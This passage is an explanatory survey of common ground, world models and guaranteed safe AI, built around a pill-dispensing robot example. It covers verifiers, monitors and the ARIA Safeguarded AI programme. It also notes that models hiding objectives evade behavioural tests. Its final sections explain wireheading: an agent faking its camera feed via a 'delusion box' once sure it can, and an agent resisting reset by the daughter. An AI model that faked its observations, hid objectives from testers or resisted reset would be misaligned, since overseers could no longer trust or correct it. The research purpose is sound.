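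Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model showed no ability to build common ground. They had switched off its extended reasoning so that it would reply quickly, which probably affected the result. With reasoning on, pairs of models kept their accuracy between 83% and 100% with no steady fall, though the researchers ran each of these versions at most twice and one basket changes accuracy by eight points. Accuracy that high leaves little room for improvement, so it cannot show whether the models were building common ground. Their descriptions stayed long, which suggests they were not.

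When an assistant asks a question, people may also think it understands more than it does. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant to plan purchases, trips and dinners. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as a deadline.

Participants who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing an answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of faults in parts of the plan that a question had covered, and 43% of faults elsewhere. Some of the extra trust was reasonable, since the questions made the answers fit people's preferences better, and participants also accepted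 correct answers more often. But a grandmother who has just told the assistant that she likes to take her pill with tea may be less likely to notice that it has scheduled the wrong pill.

### Worden's case for an explicit common ground

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, concludes that AI systems will not be reliable until common ground is a separate, visible part of them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

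1. What words mean in a conversation depends on the common ground, so a system that talks to people reliably must represent one.
2. That representation must be stable, and the system must be able to examine it. To ask a sensible question, for example, it has to register that it does not know something and that the user might.
3. Common ground includes what people know, want and expect, and it is part of a world model. The world model must therefore cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one.
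4. Nobody can construct a workable theory of a large neural network, so nobody can prove that facts stored in one will stay put.
5. Engineers must therefore build the common ground and the world model with conventional software, and give them a veto over what the language model says.

Worden accepts a drawback of the third step. Theories of human behaviour are much less predictive than physics, so the social part of the model would have to spread its probabilities widely and block more actions. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether an outstretched hand means consent or resignation would often have to stop and ask.

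The argument depends most on its fourth step. Worden compares a neural network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even after 120 correct answers, we would know nothing about the next one. That is true of an arbitrary table, but training does not produce arbitrary tables. For example, Beckmann and colleagues' account of the random-walk taxi network was compact enough to suggest a repair that worked. For small networks, engineers have even proved statements that cover whole ranges of inputs, as Katz and colleagues did in 2017 for networks of about 300 units that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions.

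Worden also argues that a network cannot supply stable facts because nobody can prove that its facts are stable, which does not follow. People keep track of common ground without any such proof about their brains. His claim that language models have only patterns of words is also hard to reconcile with Othello-GPT's internal board. However, a proof about 300 units does not carry over to a large language model, and the taxi network lost track of its location despite its accurate map. The fourth step supports keeping a record outside the network that people can inspect, but it does not show that networks are incapable of common ground.

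The weak point of an outside record is the step that turns conversation into entries. Worden wants conventional software to do this and calls it a hard research problem. Suppose the grandmother says she has taken her pill, meaning that she took it out of the box, and the record then contains "pill taken tonight: yes". The entry is wrong, even though it is explicit and engineers can prove that it will not drift.

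In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how much a record helps. In their 160 scenarios, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts the proposal in one version and ignores it in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second, and it received credit only if it did both. No combination of four small, fast models and several memory systems succeeded in more than 23% of these pairs. Access to the full conversation did not solve the problem.

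Given only the proposals, a Qwen model scored 9% and a DeepSeek model scored 7%. Adding an explicit note of whether the user had accepted them raised those scores to 34% and 41%, while a Gemini model stayed near zero. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding a layer that records acceptance and checks consequential actions against the record. This check resembles Worden's veto, and the improvement suggests that the veto matters as much as the record.

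### Whether networks converge without help

This effort would matter less if capable systems naturally came to represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text.

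Their measure compares neighbours. Take n pictures with captions, and let V(i) be the k pictures whose vectors in a vision model lie closest to that of picture i. Let L(i) be the k items whose captions lie closest to caption i in a language model. The score is

m = (1/n) Σ |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k

or the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher against vision models, which is the main evidence for convergence between text and images. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the best score was about 0.16. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the overlap is real, but it amounts to fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a strong result with some noise or a weak one.

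Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks score higher on common similarity measures for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours survived. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, report that this agreement also weakens when the comparison set grows from about a thousand items to millions. In a small set, a pillbox's nearest neighbours may be any household objects, whereas in a large set the models have to agree about which pillboxes are alike. Some decline is expected because chance agreement also falls, but the decline still matters here because the pill example depends on fine distinctions.

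The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, gives a reason to expect convergence on concepts in particular. Most details of a system have no effect far away from it. A pill contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on the grandmother's week depends on a few facts, such as the drug, the dose and whether she swallowed it. Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to learn to summarize systems by such facts, and the summaries to be roughly the concepts people already use.

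Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved part of this as a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. One agent has a concept A that it could work out from either observation alone. The other has a variable B that accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent once B is known. Then A is a function of B. Since A can be worked out from each observation separately, and the observations are independent given B, A must be independent of itself given B, which is possible only if B determines A.

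The theorem guarantees a translation only under strict conditions. Let X₁ be the lid log and X₂ a urine test. The lid log alone can't establish whether the grandmother swallowed the pill, so "swallowed" fails the condition for A and the theorem doesn't cover it. Her consent also fails, because neither her words nor her outstretched hand settles whether she gave it. The theorem also assumes that people and machines make the same predictions, which they seldom do.

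Networks that behave identically can still work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture. People had bred some of them on a website by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, and the researchers trained others by the usual method to draw the same pictures. In the network bred to draw a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth, whereas similar changes to the trained copy mostly distorted the picture. A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model, but the shortest-path taxi networks showed something similar, predicting turns almost perfectly without a sound map.

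### Training towards human judgements

If convergence is partial, developers can push. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this for vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They started from millions of judgements in which people had looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. A model makes the same choice from its similarity scores s. The probability that it picks C from A, B and C is

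e^s(A,B) / (e^s(A,B) + e^s(A,C) + e^s(B,C))

Suppose a model gives a pill and a shirt button a similarity of 2, the pill and a water glass 1, and the button and the glass 0. It will pick the glass as the odd one out 67% of the time, because the pill and the button look alike. If people mostly pick the button, training raises the similarity the model gives the pill and the glass.

The human judgements covered only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a large model safely. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore fitted a small adapter to one model, used the adapted model to judge a much larger set of pictures, and trained other models to match its judgements. The retrained models' judgements of new pictures were closer to people's. These models also learned new categories better from a few examples and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of image.

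This brings the content of the models closer together, at least for photographs of things. It does not make that content mutually known or show where in the network a particular concept lies. It also aligns the models with an average over many people.

### Whose model

Averaging people's beliefs works well when their differences are accidental, but badly when they really disagree. Suppose the grandmother is 80% sure that the heart pill makes her dizzy, and her doctor puts the chance at 20%. The average is 50%, which neither of them believes, and it discards what each of them knows. She has noticed that the dizziness comes an hour after the pill, and the doctor knows how rarely this dose causes it. A better model would combine the two pieces of evidence, and a supervised change of dose could test the result.

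Disagreement about categories is harder to resolve because no measurement settles it. If the robot holds out the pill six times until the grandmother gives in, some people will call that reminding and others pressuring. Suppose 60% of the people who label training examples choose "reminding". A system that learns to predict the most common label will output "reminding" every time, and the minority view disappears from its model even if the grandmother holds it.

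In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) argues against looking for a single correct representation. In his view, people with different models notice different errors, so merging the models removes a way to detect mistakes. The grandmother's model includes dizziness, which the robot's two-state table lacks. Takahashi wants AI systems to translate between people's models and make explicit what each translation loses, and he describes the aim as "processability, not agreement". This extends the translation sense of sharing to several people at once.

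The proposal is still theoretical, and translation may not always be possible. Rane and colleagues give the example of Aristotle's and Newton's physics, which both use the word "motion" but use it to explain such different things that the claims of one can't be assessed in the terms of the other. Takahashi also denies that all conclusions are equally valid, so somebody has to decide which differences are valuable perspectives and which are mistakes.

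Societies have procedures for some of these decisions. Rane and colleagues point to courts and elected governments, which keep redrawing the boundaries of contested values case by case. One such boundary is whether a patient is capable of refusing treatment, which doctors and courts in many countries decide under rules that the patient can challenge. A robot could record the grandmother's, the daughter's and the doctor's descriptions of the evening, labelled by name. It would still need a rule for whose description to act on when the grandmother pushes the pill away.

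## Checking: what a world model can be tested against

The grandmother, her daughter and her doctor could agree on a description of the evening and all be wrong. To check the description, someone has to compare it with something that does not depend on it, such as a document, a measurement, an expert's judgement or, for some claims, a mathematical proof.

### Answers with citations

Suppose the grandmother asks the text assistant whether she can drink grapefruit juice with her heart pill. A language model can answer from what it learned in training, but she has no source to look up. Developers often add one through retrieval. In a typical system, a program splits a collection of documents, such as drug leaflets, into short passages and converts each into a vector. It converts the question into a vector too, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and adds them to the prompt. The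 model then writes an answer and cites the passages that support it. This is epistemic grounding, and it lets a pharmacist open the leaflet and check the claim.

The search may still find the leaflet for another drug, or the model may add something the leaflet doesn't support. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, published in December 2024, measures how well models keep their answers to what a source supports. Each of its 1,719 tasks gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request to answer using only that document. Three language models from different companies judge the answer. They first reject answers that don't address the request, so a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. They then check whether the document supports everything in the answer, and the benchmark averages their verdicts.

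The best model at launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. In December 2025, Google DeepMind included a revised version in a broader set of tests, on which Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8% overall. The two scores are not comparable, because the broader set also covers memory, web search and questions about images.

Because the benchmark supplies the document, a high score does not show that the answer is true. Suppose the doctor halved the grandmother's dose last week, but the assistant's copy of her prescription still gives the old one. An assistant that repeats the old dose is faithful to its source, but she would take twice as much as she should.

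A citation can also be circular. If the assistant writes "pill taken" in a log because the grandmother said so, and later cites the log as evidence that she took it, the only evidence is still her message. Documents are most reliable for questions they settle directly. The current prescription is the best evidence of what the doctor prescribed, but it doesn't show what the grandmother took.

### What a clean record proves

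A measurement can show that a document is wrong, as when a urine test contradicts a log, but it is harder to show that a model is right, especially about rare events. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. According to the paper, the car's failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, if conditions stay the same.

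Even under that condition, the conclusion is too strong. A car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the pill robot goes 1,000 evenings without causing a double dose, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000.

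Conditions may also change because of the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The grandmother might also stop counting her pills once she trusts the robot to do it.

For some properties, even a very long record is weak evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same record as a model with no hidden objective. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the claim. They examined seven laws and policy frameworks in detail and concluded that none consistently matched its demands to the access outside testers have.

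Seth and Sankarapu accept that testing outputs is often enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or robustness to specified changes. To check for hidden objectives, they want evaluators to examine a model's internal activity as well. Their ratings of the laws involve judgement, but the point about hidden objectives does not depend on those ratings.

### What an expert can notice

An expert can find an omission that has not yet caused an error. A pharmacist who read the two-state table from the first section would see at once that it had no row for a double dose. Comparing the table's predictions with what happened each evening might not reveal the missing row for months, because the grandmother might not take two pills until then.

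The expert needs a model small enough to read. With 20 yes-or-no facts about an evening, such as whether the grandmother has eaten, there are 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. If the robot has five possible actions, a full table needs over five million rows. A causal model is far smaller because it specifies which facts directly affect which others. If each fact depends on the robot's action and three other facts, the model needs 20 × 2³ × 5 = 800 probabilities. A pharmacist and a doctor could review those in a few days, although they would also have to check that the facts the model leaves unconnected don't directly affect each other.

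Experts can also share a mistake. If they all wrongly believe that the pill never causes dizziness, the grandmother's own account might be the best evidence that the model is incomplete.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues think advanced AI needs stronger evidence than a record of successful tests. They compare it to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand structures better. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

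- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states, in the terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The pill robot could use a powerful AI system that nobody understands, as long as the verifier approves every plan before it reaches the motors. The verifier doesn't need to be as powerful as the AI system, because a program with a few hundred lines of code can check a proof even when finding that proof was extremely hard.

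Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modeling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the pill robot.

| Level | World model | What it could mean for the pill robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and design | The robot learns to hand over pills by copying examples |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network generates video of what the grandmother will do next |
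| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough probability to models that people have made | The system proposes many accounts of how she takes her pills, and researchers check that it takes the published ones seriously |
| 3 | One or more causal models that experts have fully audited | A pharmacist and a doctor review every fact and connection |
| 4 | Models that are provably sound simplifications of the laws of physics | A model of the arm gives proven limits on its speed and force |
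| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The control program never sends two "release pill" commands within 20 hours by its own clock |

Level 5 needs no world model because the claim concerns only the program's commands, so it gives no assurance about whether the lock works or what the grandmother does with the pill. Level 1 has a model, but its limits are hard to establish. Wang and colleagues explain that a simulator based on physical equations can come with explicit conditions under which the equations apply, while a learned simulator depends on its data and how well it generalises. One robot can combine levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

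Specifications have their own scale, from none at level 0 to a complete description of everything people might want at level 7. A specification can be narrower than a reward function that tries to capture all of someone's preferences. For example, it might only forbid two pills within 20 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing after that.

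Even a narrow specification can fail if it uses a substitute for the real aim. If the specification requires the pillbox lid to open every evening, the robot can satisfy it by opening the lid itself. This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

Verification ranges from none at level 0 to a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees require at least level 8, at which the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has covered. At level 9, the verifier provides a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

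### A proof about the pillbox

Suppose the robot controls a locked box and releases one pill at eight each evening. The specification is that the grandmother never swallows two heart pills within 20 hours. In a simple world model, she either swallows each pill immediately or never swallows it. The proof is then easy, because the robot releases pills 24 hours apart.

But she might put Monday's pill in her pocket and swallow it with Tuesday's. The proof is logically valid, but its world model leaves out something she can do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. The model does not have to predict which behaviour the person will choose, or even assign probabilities to them. This approach can handle Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody knows the probabilities, as well as ordinary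 uncertainty.

Once the set includes saved pills, the verifier rejects the original plan and returns the Monday pill as a counterexample. The robot needs a stricter rule, such as releasing a new pill only once it has the previous one back, or 20 hours after a sensor inside the previous pill signals that she swallowed it. At most one pill would then be unaccounted for at any time, and the specification would hold whether she swallowed, hid or returned each pill. The proof still assumes that the sensor never sends a false signal and that she has no other supply.

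The stricter rule could cause missed doses. At the detection rates given earlier for ingestible sensors, the robot would fail to detect a swallowed pill about once every 20 to 110 doses, and the box would then stay locked until someone intervened. Missing a heart pill can be dangerous too, so a fuller specification would have to limit both double doses and missed doses. There may be no rule based on such a sensor that satisfies both limits.

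Other machines can't always stop safely either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car cannot simply switch off its controller on the road, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For the pill robot, the backup might be a call to the daughter, who could count the remaining pills and ask her mother what happened.

### What the guarantee is worth

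Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple formula to show how errors in the model weaken a proof. Suppose a plan is provably safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A guarantee of at least a 37% chance of safety is weak, though the actual chance may be far higher, since many errors in the model would do no harm.

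The formula also requires e to be an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If e is only the overall chance of an error at each step, and errors at different steps can depend on each other in any way, the lower limit is 1 − ne, which is zero in this example.

We have to estimate e from observations because it describes how well the model fits the world, which the proof can't establish. The 3/n rule applies again, so showing with 95% confidence that e is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 steps without an error. Raising the guarantee from 37% to 99% over 1,000 steps would require an e of about 0.00001, and about 300,000 error-free steps to support it. At one step per evening, that means watching one home for over 800 years, or 800 homes for about a year. The other homes would also have to be similar enough to the grandmother's for the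 estimate to apply to hers.

One response is to make each guarantee cover a shorter period. Over ten steps, an e of 0.001 gives a lower limit of 99%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or move to a safe state. Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a verifier that checks only that a simpler backup controller could still recover over the next couple of steps.

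Shorter proofs are easier to find, but they do not remove the accumulated risk. A robot that renews its approval every ten steps using the same faulty model still has 1,000 chances to go wrong over 1,000 steps. The risk falls only if someone uses the pauses to look for errors. Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with the sensor data and hands control to the backup when they disagree. On the evening the grandmother pockets a pill, the monitor might detect that the expected signal never came.

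### Keeping several theories

A robot that relies on one theory of the grandmother's behaviour may be confident and wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a system called Scientist AI that keeps many theories and gives each a probability. As Worden describes it, Scientist AI has a world model that forms theories from evidence and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions, giving several possible answers with their probabilities. It does not act on the world, but it could check another AI system by estimating the risk of each action that system proposes.

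If T is a theory and D is the evidence, the probability of harm from an action a is

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(harm | a, T) × P(T | D)

where the sum covers all the theories. Suppose the system gives 90% probability to the theory that the grandmother swallows every pill she takes from the box, and 10% to the theory that she sometimes saves them. Releasing another pill has a 0.1% chance of causing a double dose under the first theory and a 30% chance under the second (all the numbers here are invented). The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%. A robot that used only the more probable theory would put it at 0.1% and might go ahead.

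Now suppose the daughter finds a pill in a coat pocket, which had a 2% chance under the first theory and a 50% chance under the second. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the second theory from 10% to about 74%, and the risk from another pill to about 22%.

This calculation is easy with two theories but usually impossible to do exactly with very many. Dalrymple and colleagues describe ways to train neural networks to approximate P(T | D), and the approximation should become more accurate with more computing power. People could also inspect the theories if the system had to express them in a form that translates into ordinary language.

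More computing power would not help if every theory left out the cause of the problem. For example, if the pharmacy put the wrong drug in the box and none of the theories included that possibility, the system could calculate perfectly and still miss the danger.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. In January 2026, Worden still described the system as a proposal.

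### Software proofs and the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that supporters of guaranteed safe AI expect far more of proofs than engineers have ever achieved. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify its landing software. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not a broken transistor or the landing itself. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

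Dickson would accept rough estimates of failure rates, but thinks supporters are promising near-certain safety in the physical world. Ammann replies that a proof can also establish an upper limit on risk, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats. A weaker proof can show only that an estimate will approach the correct value with more computing time. This answers the objection that guaranteed safe AI promises a zero failure rate, but any such limit still depends on the world model.

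For that reason, Ammann wants the model to be sound, meaning that its claims are true, even if imprecise. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature turns out to be 20. A pillbox model that allows for the grandmother hiding, returning or swallowing a pill is also imprecise, but it can support a proof.

### People as part of the model

This imprecision becomes a much bigger problem when people are involved. If the robot's model allows the grandmother to do anything she is physically capable of, she might grab its arm, swap the pills or take a second supply from a drawer, so hardly any robot action would be safe in every case. If the model rules out some of these behaviours to let the robot do its job, the proof depends on the judgement that she won't do them.

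In comments on Ammann's post, one reader asked how anyone could build a sound model of this kind for human psychology. Another dismissed the idea that such models could be both sound and informative, and thought monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and a monitor can detect when those conditions have failed.

Ammann largely concedes the difficulty with people, writing that guaranteed safe AI suits areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. A grid operator can rely on averages across millions of kettles, but a robot dealing with one grandmother has no such average to use. Ammann also rules out chatbots as a promising use, because ordinary language covers too much for anyone to specify safety formally.

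This concession weakens one of the original paper's examples, household robots that help people without harming them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the world model for this example only as covering different homes, tasks and limits on the robot. They do not explain how it would represent the person receiving help. Worden's demand for a model of the social world would make that omission more serious.

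### Unknown starting conditions

Even a perfect theory of how the body works would not predict what a pill will do to the grandmother without information about the current state of her body. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot establish whether a molecule is toxic to people. Dickson argues that measuring starting conditions can be the hardest part of modelling. A project at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain.

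Ammann replies that a model needs complete starting data only if it has to be precise. For example, suppose the grandmother takes 5 mg of a drug every evening and her body removes at least half of what is there each day. If she has at most 10 mg in her body after tonight's pill, at most 5 mg will remain tomorrow, and the next pill will bring it back to at most 10 mg. The same reasoning applies every day after that, so the amount never exceeds 10 mg. Nobody needs to know the exact amount or exactly how fast her body removes it.

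Somebody still needs to know that she starts below 10 mg and that her body removes at least half each day. If her kidneys begin to fail, the second assumption may become false while the proof remains valid. A blood test could detect the change, but rechecking the proof would not.

The same disagreement arises over a harder problem, building a machine that makes DNA to order but provably never makes anything dangerous. Dickson thinks predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also says the necessary biology is far beyond the state of the art.

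Ammann admits that the full plan is beyond current capabilities, and proposes a narrower test of whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This would require modelling only tiny patches of the cell's surface, though it would also block some useful gene therapies. A proof that a virus cannot enter human cells by itself would still leave some dangers because, as Dickson notes, someone could insert a harmful sequence into the cells with gene-editing tools.

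### Audits and inspections

A good model is of little use if people cannot check it or confirm that it describes the machine they are using. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine on the table is the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden changes. He expects any such guarantee to require intensive and continuous inspection, which AI companies might refuse. Someone using the machine over the internet would have even less chance of checking.

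Ammann suggests using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular system. This could show that the robot runs the approved software, but someone still has to trust the hardware. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, lists showing that a proof belongs to a particular system among its open challenges.

Experts' time is another limit. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but sees little evidence that it will soon solve the problems of modelling and specification. Ammann replies that AI can also suggest parts of a model, find contradictions and produce examples that the model's designers overlooked. An AI assistant might, for example, ask the pharmacist what happens if the grandmother keeps Monday's pill.

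Such assistants may speed up an audit, but people still have to decide whether their suggestions are right. The thesis recognises that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. For example, more proofs about the pillbox would not help the pharmacist discover a second bottle in the bedroom.

### Every method makes assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models by arguing that any way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, which could be wrong. A tester, for example, assumes that the system will meet conditions like those in the tests. An explicit world model at least lets other people examine and dispute the assumptions. They also argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to establish that a system is safe, presumably no method can ensure its safety.

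The first part of this seems right. If the pillbox proof explicitly includes the assumption that the grandmother has no other pills, her daughter can see it and look for more in the bedroom. A robot trained only on examples might make the same assumption without anyone noticing.

The last step is less convincing, because some safety measures need much less detailed assumptions than others. If the robot never handles pills, it cannot hand over a second one, and we can establish this without a model of the grandmother's habits. Dalrymple and colleagues could call this a very simple world model, but then the claim that safety needs a world model becomes much weaker, because it no longer implies that safety requires a detailed model of people.

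They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it would show that accurate world models are possible. But an attacker may need to understand only one weakness, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route to the harm it rules out. A model inside the dangerous system would also be of little use to an auditor who could not read it.

### What the research programmes have produced

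The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple set it up, and Ammann now directs it. According to the thesis, the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

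The plan has since changed considerably. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for it because general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

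The programme's applications have narrowed too. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says it is still building and testing its open-source toolkit.

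Some of the earlier work on physical systems continues. One team has interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The team has made progress on modelling but has not yet shown that an AI system can run a supply chain under a safety guarantee.

Cybersecurity is a better place to start because a program's world model can consist mainly of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do, so it need not predict how a particular person will behave. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme whose formally verified software withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. According to the thesis, the effort needed for such proofs has scaled poorly with system size, which is the problem ARIA hopes AI will solve.

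ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to a failure to model the physical world. Even so, the programme will now provide less evidence about whether guarantees can work in settings with people. The thesis lists robots in human environments as a possible application, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

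## Connecting human goals to a machine's own model

A robot that gives a grandmother her pill needs a goal as well as an accurate world model. Her family wants her to swallow the pill, and the simplest way to train the robot is to reward it whenever its camera records her doing so. The recording is usually accurate, but a robot that can interfere with its camera can produce the same recording when she hasn't swallowed the pill.

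### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied idealised agents that can rewrite what they observe. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. When the environment sends an observation o, the box replaces it with d(o), and the agent chooses the function d as part of its action. The box represents any way a machine might change its own inputs, such as holding a photograph in front of its camera.

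Suppose the agent's reward is part of what it observes, with a maximum of 1. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box has an expected reward of at least p, because if the box exists, the agent can use it to set its reward to 1. Leaving the box alone has an expected reward of at most pr̄ + (1 − p), assuming a reward of 1 if the box doesn't exist. The agent will therefore use the box once p is above 1/(2 − r̄). For example, a robot that expects an average reward of 0.8 from honest reminders will start faking its camera feed by the time it is about 83% sure that it can.

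Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent that seeks a particular observation can fake it, and an agent that tries to predict its observations can make them predictable. Only an agent that tries to learn as much as possible avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has invented. But that agent would be a poor carer, since it might learn more from a missed pill than from one that was taken.

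They present most of these results as arguments rather than complete proofs. They also consider agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent that only tries to survive, because only losing its code can still threaten its reward. A pill robot like this would have a reason to stop the daughter from resetting it, but no reason to remind her mother.

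### Utility over a learned model

This kind of self-deception is often called wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to avoid it. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h, which contains both its observations and its actions. It then calculates the utility of that history as

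u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where the sum covers the possible histories z of the model's states. For the pill robot, z would include whether the grandmother swallowed the pill.

The table compares the two kinds of goal, using the earlier figures of an 80% chance that she swallows the pill with a reminder and a 50% chance without one. It leaves out the nuisance of reminders and assumes that an uncovered camera is always right.

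| Action | Expected reward for the camera reading "swallowed" | Expected reward for the inferred fact that she swallowed |
|---|---|---|
| Remind her | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Show the camera a photograph of her swallowing a pill | 1 | 0.5 |

A robot rewarded for the reading will use the photograph, while one rewarded for the inferred fact will remind her. The photograph does not mislead the second robot's inference because the robot's history of actions includes putting the photograph there. This is why Hibbard makes utility depend on actions as well as observations.

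A goal about the state of the environment can also give an agent a reason to keep observing. In one of his two examples, a variable that the agent can observe directly takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, averaging 0.875 points per step. If it replaces its observations with invented ones, it can only guess, and it averages 0.5.

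Hibbard acknowledges that these examples do not prove that every agent of this kind will avoid deceiving itself. In a perfectly predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. He does prove that an agent will keep its utility function if it rewrites itself only when the change is a strict improvement. But the proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, which would be hard to guarantee for a robot in a kitchen.

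Designers must also define utility over the right states of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that an agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the "inner state", the part of the world that excludes any distortion of its own signals. But a robot's reward signal is also part of the world, so if designers define utility as the value of that signal, the robot will still set it to its maximum.

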